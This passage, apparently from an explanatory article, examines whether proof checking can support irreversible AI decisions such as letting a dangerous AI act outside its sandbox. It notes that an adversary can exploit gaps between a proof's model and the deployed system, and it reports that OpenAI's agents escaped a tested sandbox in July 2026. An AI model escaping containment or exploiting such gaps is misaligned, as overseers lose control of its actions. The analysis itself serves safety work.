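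The bottom row of the table is for irreversible decisions, such as letting a dangerous AI act outside its sandbox because it has proved its plan safe. A hunt alone cannot support a one-in-a-million limit. Starting from a 50% chance of a bug, the hunters would need to detect 99.9999% of exploitable bugs, and demonstrating that would take about three million planted bugs.

Even with a perfect checker, Kang and Kim write, a safety proof holds in practice only under three other conditions: the logic must be consistent, the definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model must match the deployed system. Mathematicians don't need the last condition, but an adversary can attack it directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

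People can sometimes avoid the bottom row by splitting the decision into reversible steps. They could run an AI's program on a copy of the system, then on a small part of the real one, and re-check the proof with newer kernels before each step. That works for a software update, but not for an action whose first step does the damage.
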